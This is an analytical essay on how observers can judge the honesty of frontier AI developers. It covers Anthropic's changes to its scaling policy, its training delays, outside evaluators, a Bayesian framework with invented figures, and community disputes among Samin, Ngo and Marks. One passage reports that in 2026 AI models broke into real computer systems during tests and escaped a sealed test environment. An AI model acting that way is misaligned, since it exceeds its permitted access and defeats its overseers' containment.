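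The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. One of its indicators is whether a company answered its survey. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a developer can lose marks for disagreeing with a policy. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but two of the seven had opposed OpenAI in disputes. Musk offered Stuart Russell's testimony in his lawsuit against the company, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, the group that OpenAI subpoenaed. That doesn't show that either graded unfairly, but critics' assessments call for the same caution as companies' claims.

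The institute also concluded that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct or lobbying. This mismatch could come from deceit, self-deception or a failure to live up to sincere aims.

A reader of AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, questioned whether developers should be compared by their practices. The site had rated Anthropic and OpenAI the least bad developers on that basis. The reader pointed out that the two companies' position might be much worse for safety than that of an AI laboratory inside a large technology company with many other sources of revenue. Google DeepMind's staff, for example, hold shares in Google's parent company, whose value depends less on AI, at least in the short term.

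Suppose Northgate's good practices halve the risk from each model it builds, but it has to release three times as many models as a division of a large company would, because it has nothing else to sell. It would get better grades than the division and still create about one and a half times as much total risk. The Future of Life Institute's scores can't rule this out, since nearly all of its indicators measure practices. The scores can still be useful for judging motives. If Northgate behaves better than one would expect from its position, that counts in favour of its leaders, even if the world would be safer without the company.

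### The promise that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows a comparison of one company before and after a policy change. In the last version before the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

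Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists several other changes. The old policy set out safeguards for two levels of capability beyond current models, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic had planned to protect its most dangerous future models against theft by hostile governments, but now only recommends this for the industry as a whole. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. The remaining threshold is for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

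Anthropic kept its safeguards, including filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it also promised to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. The promise therefore applies where waiting would put Anthropic at the least competitive disadvantage, much as the leader in a race model can be more cautious when its lead is large.

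The company explained the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act, that it might need safeguards that no company could build alone, and that tests couldn't show clearly when a model had become dangerous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

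Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, gave a somewhat different account. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he had pushed for the change for about a year and saw it mainly as a correction of design flaws. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without something like a pause, which might last for years, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone.

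He also describes a problem with the old policy that critics had suspected more often than they had proved. Staff knew that declaring a model dangerous would have severe consequences for the company, and he felt that this put "distortive pressures" on its assessment of risk. People inside frontier developers rarely admit so directly to the conditions that produce motivated reasoning. Anthropic responded by making the consequences of declaring a model dangerous less severe. It could also have kept its original promise and removed the temptation to understate risk by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

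### How well the explanations fit

Anthropic seems to have changed its RSP in response to changing costs. By its own account, it introduced the filters and related safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and it kept that part of its promise. It changed the policy when the next part looked likely to become very expensive. Zarkesh gives a smaller example of the same pattern. Anthropic decided to stop guaranteeing business customers that it wouldn't retain their data, then reversed the decision. Zarkesh attributes the reversal to competition.

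Good faith under pressure explains much of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have kept the promise and then used an exception in the old policy, which allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without similar ones. They think dropping the promise openly was more honest. They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

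They also make a criticism that fits the explanation of self-serving belief. If Anthropic thinks that only collective action can solve the problem, it should have campaigned harder for strong regulation. It could also have made easy promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. When a company follows its argument only far enough to free itself from a commitment, observers have some reason to suspect the argument. Amodei's later proposals for binding legislation have partly met this criticism.

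The case for deceit depends on what Anthropic's leaders intended while people still relied on the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some critics say Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression, but says Anthropic always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund describe the original exception as much narrower. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

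So Karnofsky seems to overstate how clear the warning was. But an inaccurate defence in 2026 doesn't prove that anyone made a false promise in 2023, and nobody has published a private message from that year that would prove it.

The assurance that replaced the promise is also harder for outsiders to check. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders could at least try to find out whether Anthropic had the safeguards its old policy required, but the new assurance depends on its leaders' beliefs, which the pressure may have distorted.

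### What changed in the summer of 2026

The companies also began to face pressure to slow down. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. OpenAI then halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reports that the company's extra monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

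Anthropic paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for both companies' pauses. But the letter and the incidents came at about the same time, so the companies may have been responding to criticism, new evidence of danger, or both. An honest developer should slow down when its models start breaking into other people's computers, even without public criticism. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that neither company stopped entirely.

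Some of Anthropic's precautions came before the public pressure. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in a campaign that began in April, and it paused most new product features. It also froze changes to its training exercises for about a month that spring and found faults in more than 10 percent of the exercises. Anthropic had a commercial reason for some of this, because its newest models were valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to steal. Still, the timing counts against the idea that the company acts only under public pressure.

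### How much its later sacrifices cost

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In his explanation, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that no incident had forced the decision and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

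Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from making models more capable. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this may have been a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

There are reasons to think that the delay set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. It didn't affect any product on sale, and Anthropic already had an unreleased model that was clearly more capable than those products. The company could use the idle chips for other work, and better security protects its property as well as the public. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days before the announcement. A suspicious reader will notice that investors had already paid for their shares by then. A sympathetic one can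 reply that a fall in the share price would now hurt the founders and staff directly.

The delay is in tension with Anthropic's argument in February that pausing while others moved forward could make the world less safe. Nine months later, the company slowed down alone and called this responsible. The two positions are compatible if competition leaves room for a short delay but not for a pause of several years. In that case, though, competition can't excuse every decision the company's leaders make.

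Letting outsiders in was a different kind of sacrifice, because Anthropic gave up some control over what the public learns. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic had promised such access in September. It and other companies had also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators, so it wasn't accepting this burden entirely alone.

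Three weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. If METR is right, the reluctance to declare a threshold crossed may have persisted after the old policy ended, even though Karnofsky had hoped to overcome it by making such a declaration less burdensome.

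METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. There are good safety and commercial reasons to do this. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

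A deceptive company could have staged a delay to improve its reputation, but it would have had much less reason to show six sceptical outsiders its internal systems and let them publish their disagreements. Good faith and self-serving belief both fit the decision to let them in well, since leaders who sincerely think they are the careful ones would expect an inspection to confirm it.

### How far each kind of evidence should move an observer

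Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show how much these kinds of evidence differ in strength. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20 percent chance that Northgate's leaders are deceiving the public about their aims and an 80 percent chance that they are acting in good faith, which for now includes sincere but self-serving belief. All the starting figures are invented and do not describe a real company.

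Northgate drops a safety promise. The observer thinks that deceivers would do this 90 percent of the time, and that people acting in good faith under the same pressure would do it 60 percent of the time. The new estimate of deceit is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 27 percent.

Then either a court releases a note in which a leader admits the promise was never sincere, or Northgate makes a real sacrifice for safety.

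| Evidence | Chance of it under deceit | Chance of it under good faith | Estimate of deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate drops a promise | 90% | 60% | Rises from 20% to 27% |
| A private admission then comes to light | 20% | 1% | Rises from 27% to 88% |
| Northgate instead makes a costly sacrifice | 10% | 30% | Falls from 27% to 11% |

The broken promise is weak evidence of deception because an honest company might well have broken it too. The admission is strong evidence, even though most deceivers never leave one, because people acting in good faith almost never write such a thing. Few real documents are that clear. For the disputed lines in Greg Brockman's journal, the probabilities under good faith and under deception should be much closer together.

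A sacrifice is weaker evidence when the company gives up less. If Northgate had another strong model in reserve, a deceiver might announce a delay 25 percent of the time instead of 10, and the estimate would fall only from 27 to 24 percent. Observers should also be careful about counting related sacrifices separately. Two independent sacrifices with the original figures would lower the estimate to 4 percent, but a second sacrifice adds little if it belongs to the same publicity campaign or the same sincere change of strategy as the first.

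Dividing good faith into self-serving belief and fair judgement under pressure gives a less comforting result. Suppose the observer initially assigns a probability of 20 percent to deceit and 40 percent to each kind of good faith. Self-serving leaders would drop the promise 80 percent of the time and fair-minded ones 40 percent, which keeps the average for good faith at 60 percent. Self-serving leaders would make the sacrifice 25 percent of the time and fair-minded ones 40 percent.

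| | Deceit | Self-serving belief | Fair judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| After the dropped promise | 27% | 48% | 24% |
| After the sacrifice as well | 11% | 49% | 40% |

The sacrifice makes deceit a much less likely explanation and self-serving belief a more likely one. People who sincerely believe they are good also make sacrifices, and may then find it easier to believe their other decisions are fair.

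A record of judgements that outsiders can check would better distinguish those two explanations. Suppose that Northgate repeatedly decides that its models fall just short of a danger threshold, while evaluators with the same evidence conclude that the models have crossed it. If deceivers and self-serving leaders would each produce such a record 60 percent of the time, and fair-minded leaders 10 percent, the estimated probability of self-serving belief rises from 49 to 74 percent. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is far from such a record, because it concerns one threshold at one moment and METR called a crossing plausible rather than certain.

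## How effective altruists and safety researchers disagree

Effective altruists and AI safety researchers have examined the developers' records more closely than almost anyone else. Many of them know the leaders personally, and some have worked for the companies or invested in them. They agree on many of the facts about broken promises but disagree about what those facts prove and whether people should publicly accuse a leader of lying.

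### Samin's case against Anthropic

On 28 November 2025, Mikhail Samin, who runs two small non-profits that work on AI governance, published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* on LessWrong. He argued that Anthropic's leaders had misled staff, funders and legislators, and that when they changed their minds, they consistently moved the company towards behaving like OpenAI. He addressed the post mainly to Anthropic's employees and asked them to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

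One allegation goes back to Anthropic's first years. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major EA donor, invested early in the company and believed that Dario Amodei had committed it to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, believed the same. The writer Gwern Branwen understood from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build powerful models for safety research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said outperformed its rivals.

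Anthropic employees later told Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, that this had been a general aim and never an explicit commitment. Arnold listed six possible explanations: the listeners read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei expressed himself badly, changed his mind, chose vague words to reassure them, lied, or confused himself. Arnold thought that even careless wording was serious when someone was raising huge sums to build dangerous technology. He thought it more useful to ask how far to rely on Amodei's next reassurance than how good a person Amodei was. Amodei probably said something close to what the listeners remember, since several of them separately recall a similar message, but nobody has produced a written promise.

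Samin has better evidence about Anthropic's exit agreements. In July 2024, two months after Vox exposed OpenAI's agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked people to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company was removing these terms and that anyone who had signed was free to say so. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka suggested that this was a lie, because the agreements he knew of were perfectly clear. Neel Nanda confirmed that the agreement he had signed was "very explicit" that he couldn't mention it. McCandlish's description was wrong about at least that agreement, though he may not have read it.

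Another allegation concerns Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work. Clark warned that New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations and was "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, called the warning misleading. Clark's claim is defensible only if "smaller companies" meant companies smaller than Google, and few readers would have understood it that way.

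| Allegation | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei promised not to advance the frontier | Several people's memories of private conversations | His exact words, and whether he meant them as a promise |
| Anthropic used secret exit agreements | A signatory's account and McCandlish's reply | Whether McCandlish knew how explicit they were |
| Clark misdescribed the RAISE Act | His post and the bill | Whether he knew it was misleading |
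| Anthropic dropped safety commitments without announcing it | Successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Why it didn't announce the changes |
| Clark urged a congressman to back a federal override of state AI laws | Nothing, because Samin's sources are unnamed | Who raised the idea, and what Clark asked for |

Anthropic had removed promises from its Responsible Scaling Policy before the better-known change of February 2026. In October 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. It later removed this promise and left the removal out of its list of changes. In October 2024 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. It acknowledged this only in the notes to a later version, which attributed the change to the wrong version.

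Samin also made mistakes. He quoted an Anthropic employee as saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not lead it. When another reader questioned the quotation, Samin found that the words were Arnold's summary of a conversation, removed them and apologised.

### Untrustworthy compared with whom?

One reader summarised Samin's argument as a question of whether Anthropic's leaders were still faithful to the company's mission. Drake Thomas, who was working on pretraining at Anthropic in 2024, thought this was the wrong question. Thomas found it extremely implausible that the leaders were jointly deceiving their staff while maximising profit, because the company was full of people who had quit OpenAI over that kind of conduct.

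Thomas thought it much more likely that leaders who meant well would still do harm. They might hold biased beliefs about what served the mission, or report events selectively without feeling they were deceiving anyone. Staff who cared less about the mission might act without enough supervision. Other failures could come from incompetence, from not thinking through the consequences, or from the ordinary disorder of a big organisation, where tasks get dropped and no single person is to blame. Samin replied that this list was closer to his own view than the reader's summary was. So Anthropic's accuser and one of its employees largely agreed about how the company goes wrong, but disagreed about how harshly to describe it.

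Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the description of Anthropic as "untrustworthy". He agreed that the company had done "various shady things" and that someone should collect the evidence. But he thought Samin was trying to lower trust in Anthropic more than to understand it, and that "untrustworthy" meant little without a comparison to other AI developers, companies in general or people in general. He advised readers to treat the post as a list of links and discard most of the interpretation.

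Suppose Northgate, an AI developer, keeps eight of every ten public promises and its rivals keep six. Northgate is trustworthy compared with other AI developers, but an accounting firm with the same record would soon lose its clients. One commenter argued for holding AI companies to the same standard as accounting firms. In auditing and some safety-critical industries, companies know they'll go bankrupt if they lose their reputation for honesty, so most protect it. AI companies' customers haven't made honesty a condition of doing business, but they could.

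Samin answered that a true conclusion doesn't always need to be nuanced, because a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole. He asked Ngo for specific errors and offered to correct them. Ngo chose the claim that Anthropic was now "basically just as focused" as OpenAI on selling products. Readers couldn't tell whether this was based on knowledge of how each company divided its staff, computing power and executives' time, or only on the fact that both sell products. This is a fair criticism of that sentence, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about the exit agreements or the RAISE Act, where Samin had named a standard (telling the truth) and documented a departure from it.

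The argument then turned to the critic's motives. Ngo observed that Samin and another harsh critic were both Russian, and wondered whether people in Russia reasonably learn to expect bad faith from the powerful. Samin called this an attack based on his ethnic origin. Another reader complained that people were now psychoanalysing Anthropic's staff, Samin and Ngo, when the post's best feature was that it relied on facts.

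Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he was "so very tired of these threads". He said he had a lot of private information to the contrary, and that several of the people Samin cited had lied about Anthropic before. He also had a written list of things that would make him resign in protest. He may be right on every point, but he gave readers little they could check. One reader replied that, without more detail, Hatfield-Dodds was simply asking them to defer to his judgement.

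Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. He thought that most Anthropic staff trusted their leaders too much, and that those leaders had been "either dishonest or negligently-bad-at-self-modeling" about whether they would push the frontier. But he also thought it was probably good that they had pushed it. An OpenAI employee was glad that Anthropic existed and considered many criticisms of both companies naive. Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement was about the chance of catastrophe, because a high risk would make otherwise sensible compromises unacceptable. Someone else had held each view at different times. Differing estimates of the risk explain much of the argument about whether Anthropic does more good than harm, but they don't show whether Clark's warning was true.

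The harshest verdict came from a commenter who blamed incentives, arguing that nearly anyone would betray their principles for billions of dollars. The commenter concluded that Anthropic had gone from "probably well-intentioned" to "shamelessly evil". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another participant, disagreed. He thought that most people would refuse to risk everyone's lives for money, and that the heads of AI companies were therefore unusual. The commenter's view implies that replacing those leaders would achieve little, while Benson-Tilsen's suggests that better people might improve the companies' conduct.

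### Earlier complaints about OpenAI

Similar arguments began soon after OpenAI's founding, when Scott Alexander objected to the company. In 2017 the writer Ben Hoffman argued that OpenAI made humanity less safe, and the alignment researcher Adam Shimi later criticised how the safety community treated AI companies. Ngo recommends reading the comments on Hoffman's and Shimi's posts to see how strongly the community resisted such criticism. He can think of very few other public discussions of the subject before ChatGPT. One was a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who had worked there on a forerunner of ChatGPT.

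Hoffman's main point about OpenAI was that if a race is dangerous, another well-funded competitor makes it worse, even if its founders are sincere. The charge may have been easy to put aside partly because people who knew the founders could answer that they were thoughtful and cared about safety. That was true of many of them, but it didn't address Hoffman's point.

By 2023 critics were accusing the safety community of dishonesty. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued that many people in AI safety privately wanted to stop the race to AGI but publicly supported milder measures because these seemed more acceptable. They called this lying and thought it kept the public from learning how worried the experts were.

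One reply is that asking for less than one wants is normal in politics. Someone who wants to ban cars from a city can honestly campaign for a lower speed limit, but it is deceptive to tell residents that the lower limit will make the streets safe while believing that it won't. Whether Leahy and Alfour were right therefore depends on what each person told the public about the danger, and the policy a person supported is poor evidence of what they said.

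### Ngo's case against charity

Ngo had asked Samin to be more charitable, but nine months later he blamed charity for much of what had gone wrong. In *What just happened?*, his history of alignment research, he accuses the field of "pessimization", his word for a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. Its members wanted safety to advance faster than AI's general abilities, but they built much of what made AI useful. A central example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic worked on this method, which helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

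Ngo thinks the community failed to stop this because its members were extremely afraid to criticise powerful people and had strong norms of charity and mistake theory. As a result, it never established common knowledge of who was rationalising and who was "just straightforwardly lying". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Suppose ten researchers at Northgate privately doubt their chief executive's sincerity but keep quiet out of charity. Each sees nine colleagues who seem to trust him, and may dismiss the doubt as personal suspicion. They might learn nothing new about him from a single public accusation, but they would learn that their colleagues share their doubts, and could then act together.

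Ngo describes the people involved by adapting Ajeya Cotra's division of AI models into saints, sycophants and schemers. Saints sincerely pursue the goal they are supposed to, sycophants seek approval, and schemers pretend to share the goal while pursuing another. Ngo treats these as points on a scale from sincere to scheming. He thinks human sycophants flinch from contradicting the powerful, or even from thinking cynically about them. Sycophants can help a schemer without sharing the schemer's hidden goal, because they repeat the leader's reasons and mostly believe them.

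Ngo counts his past self among the sycophants. He joined OpenAI in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power. In 2022 or 2023, he heard Sam Altman use the overhang argument in person, defending faster progress in algorithms as a way to use up spare computing power. Ngo now says he reacted by "flinching away" from the thought that he could no longer take Altman at his word. He changed his mind when he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power that the argument had treated as a danger. He had once voted down Shimi's post, and rereading it left him "viscerally horrified" at how sycophantic he had been. He says he deserves little credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because the company dissolved the team he worked with.

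Ngo concludes that Altman had been lying about his motives. The chip plan contradicts the argument, but Altman could have believed the argument for a while because it was convenient, then dropped it when a better opportunity came along. Ngo reports no private remark in which Altman admitted that he didn't believe it, so the claim that he lied remains an allegation.

Ngo makes a more careful case against Paul Christiano, one of the most influential alignment researchers, who helped develop learning from human feedback at OpenAI. Christiano later defended that work, arguing among other things that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo points out that Christiano left out a result from shortly before ChatGPT's release, in which OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times its size trained without it. Beth Barnes, another researcher,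 thought this result was probably inflated because the model had learned the tastes of those particular raters. Ngo replied that if Christiano distrusted the result, he should have said so. The omission counts against the defence, but it is weak evidence about why Christiano left the result out.

The discussion also showed why charity is useful. Ngo had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve as they grow. Readers told him that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role as team leader, and retracted the claim, though he still suspected the source of being too generous. Public accusation worked reasonably well here because someone better informed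 read the claim and Ngo was willing to back down. If either had been missing, the claim could have stood and hurt Amodei's reputation.

Ngo wants to go further and, by default, dismiss arguments that justify risky work by what would have happened otherwise as rationalisation, unless the people making them have shown a lot of integrity, for instance by being willing to criticise their employer. He doesn't count generosity as integrity. He thinks effective altruists have trusted people too readily for giving money away or becoming vegan, a mistake exposed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor behind the fraud at FTX. One participant agreed that rationalisation was common but objected that such a strict rule would exclude too many useful projects and demand too much conformity. Another problem is that researchers who keep quiet out of fear or loyalty, or because there is little to criticise, would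 all fail the test.

### Marks's reply from Anthropic

Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. He wrote that he was probably a central example of the people Ngo wanted to persuade. He thought Ngo had a "warped view" of good science. He argued that researchers have to study simple methods before complicated ones and can't avoid questions that also bear on AI's general abilities.

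Marks then set out the argument that might change his mind. He was following much the same strategy as Christiano and others before him, so he should abandon it if it had made things worse. He accepted the comparison and wasn't going to argue that this time would be different, so his choice depended on whether the earlier work had done more harm than good. Ngo had described the harm at length but, in Marks's opinion, had assumed that the benefits were close to nothing.

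Marks could imagine a much worse situation, in which AI systems caused far more havoc, didn't produce readable text that roughly describes their reasoning, or were excellent at making money but useless for investigating their own faults. He thought earlier safety work had probably helped on several of these points, and that most of Christiano's arguments had held up well.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. He declined to provide the accounting Marks wanted because it would require judgements about alternative histories, which he thought nobody could make reliably. He compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when leaders in each country probably had locally sensible reasons to arm. He wrote that the most important points in the AI build-up usually involve someone with a banner saying "SAFETY" above their desk.

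Marks thought that this comparison applied mainly to people trying to help their favourite company win. Others were more like medics in the war, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. He tested himself by asking whether he would be happy for every AI developer to read his research. If so, he probably wasn't doing it to give Anthropic an advantage. He admitted that he had been publishing less, which was "maybe a bad sign". Some of the work was too dull to write up, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some made the models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues before releasing it.

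Ngo liked the example of the engineers and extended it. He imagined a peace movement in 1905 whose leaders go to work on weapons and make them so accurate that people invest heavily in the arms industry. The movement then contains people who sincerely want peace, people who rationalise what they wanted to do anyway, and liars. Its members can no longer tell these groups apart or act together.

Marks took this to mean that even useful research can do harm by making the label "AI safety" more respectable, since companies then use the label to recruit people for other work. He found the point reasonable but didn't want to join a campaign against the label. He preferred to write publicly about subjects he knew well, without denouncing groups or cheering for them, so that readers could take his words at face value. Ngo said the label was only part of his concern. He also wanted to know whether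 a researcher's way of reasoning was easy to corrupt.

Marks and Ngo had already agreed to continue in person, and neither had persuaded the other. Marks would change course if someone showed him that the results had been bad. Ngo doubts that anyone can measure the results, so he judges the reasoning instead, and good outcomes can't do much to reassure him. Marks's position is fairer because he named the evidence that would prove him wrong. But if the results can't be measured, a researcher could wait indefinitely for that evidence.

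### Judging conduct first

Some critics prefer not to consider motives. One of Samin's readers wrote that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and that this was enough for anyone deciding whether to rely on its next commitment. This reasoning holds as long as circumstances stay the same. If a new law removed the pressure to race, a company that had broken its word reluctantly would probably behave better, while one whose leaders had never intended to keep it might just look for another way to avoid its commitments.

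Remmelt Ellen, a long-time organiser in AI safety, took this approach in a 2025 history of Anthropic. He argued that its founders had acted "in effect" as moderate accelerationists, meaning that they sped AI up whatever they intended. His main evidence was that they rapidly scaled up the GPT models at OpenAI, then started a rival that was supposed to put safety first but competed on capabilities. In Ellen's view, each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing else they did could make up for it. He acknowledged that his analysis was unbalanced and skipped many nuances, because Anthropic's staff had already made the case for the other side.

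Ellen can make this argument without knowing anyone's intentions, but he does need to know how quickly AI would have advanced without these people, and Ngo thinks nobody can make that kind of judgement reliably. Ellen also implies intent when he writes that the founders scaled GPT "under a safety guise", since a guise is deliberate.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a major funder of AI safety, answered the part about investors. He corrected one fact, saying that FTX had not taken part in the first funding round but had bought $500 million of non-voting shares later. He was certain that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps on better terms. He thought the founders had chosen such investors to limit the influence of venture capital.

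Tallinn nevertheless accepted one criticism as fair. It draws on some philosophers' argument that people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Suppose that 20 safety-minded investors each provide 5 percent of a funding round, and each correctly believes that the others would cover the gap if one dropped out. No single investor's choice affects whether the round is funded, even though together they pay for all of it. Wei Dai, who had discussed unconscious deception with Jessica Taylor, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. But if ordinary venture capitalists were ready to invest instead, even a joint refusal would have changed who owned the company more than whether it existed.

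### What the judges stand to gain

Hatfield-Dodds, Thomas and Marks were all defending their own employer to some degree. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion in May 2026. At that valuation, an employee with one ten-thousandth of the shares would own $96.5 million of stock. Employees with that much at stake may still be right, and they know things that outsiders don't, but their confidence is weaker evidence than the same confidence from someone without a stake. Marks himself warned people choosing a career that staff at AI developers might exaggerate the good their company does.

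People who own no shares can also benefit from Anthropic's success. According to one participant on the EA Forum, some employees have made binding agreements to donate part of their stock, and the company will match their donations. The same person knew of nothing that legally binds the founders to donate. A commenter on Ngo's history asked who would get the money if Anthropic gave away $5 billion in a year, and expected it to go to people who had stayed on good terms with the donors. A charity or research group that hopes for a grant therefore has a reason to soften its criticism now. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic and also funds many of the groups that might judge it.

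In his criticism of Samin, Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. His attack on Altman is more credible because it could only cost him money, but his criticism of Anthropic targets a competitor of OpenAI. He also admitted that readers should be more sceptical of him because he recommends turning down prestigious jobs after gaining money and prestige from one.

Accusers can gain attention and status. One commenter told Ngo that his contrarian posts had probably won him more respect than his job at OpenAI had. Samin published his essay during a writing residency that required participants to publish every day, and Ngo wondered whether such a programme encouraged hasty accusations. Samin replied that he hadn't written the essay to meet that requirement, and that congratulations on it only made him sad.

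Speaking out can also hurt a researcher's job prospects. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo reports that Resolution, a research organisation, offered him a post and then withdrew the offer because his public political opinions might make it harder to hire other researchers. The reason was his politics rather than his criticism of AI companies, but other researchers could reasonably conclude that employers read what they post. Hoffman made his case against OpenAI nearly a decade ago, and Ngo thinks the wider community has hardly noticed him since.

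These interests matter most when readers have to take someone's word. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's safety policy, so the interests of whoever first noticed what was missing don't matter. But outsiders can't check Hatfield-Dodds's private information or Samin's unnamed sources. Disclosing an interest helps readers allow for bias but doesn't remove it, and people seem to find bias much easier to see in others. For example, a researcher who was at OpenAI during the events Ngo describes agreed that he had captured many of the dynamics correctly. The researcher wrote that "my main update is i was right about all this" and hoped that other people would reflect on those dynamics.

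## What each explanation implies for staff, rivals and regulators

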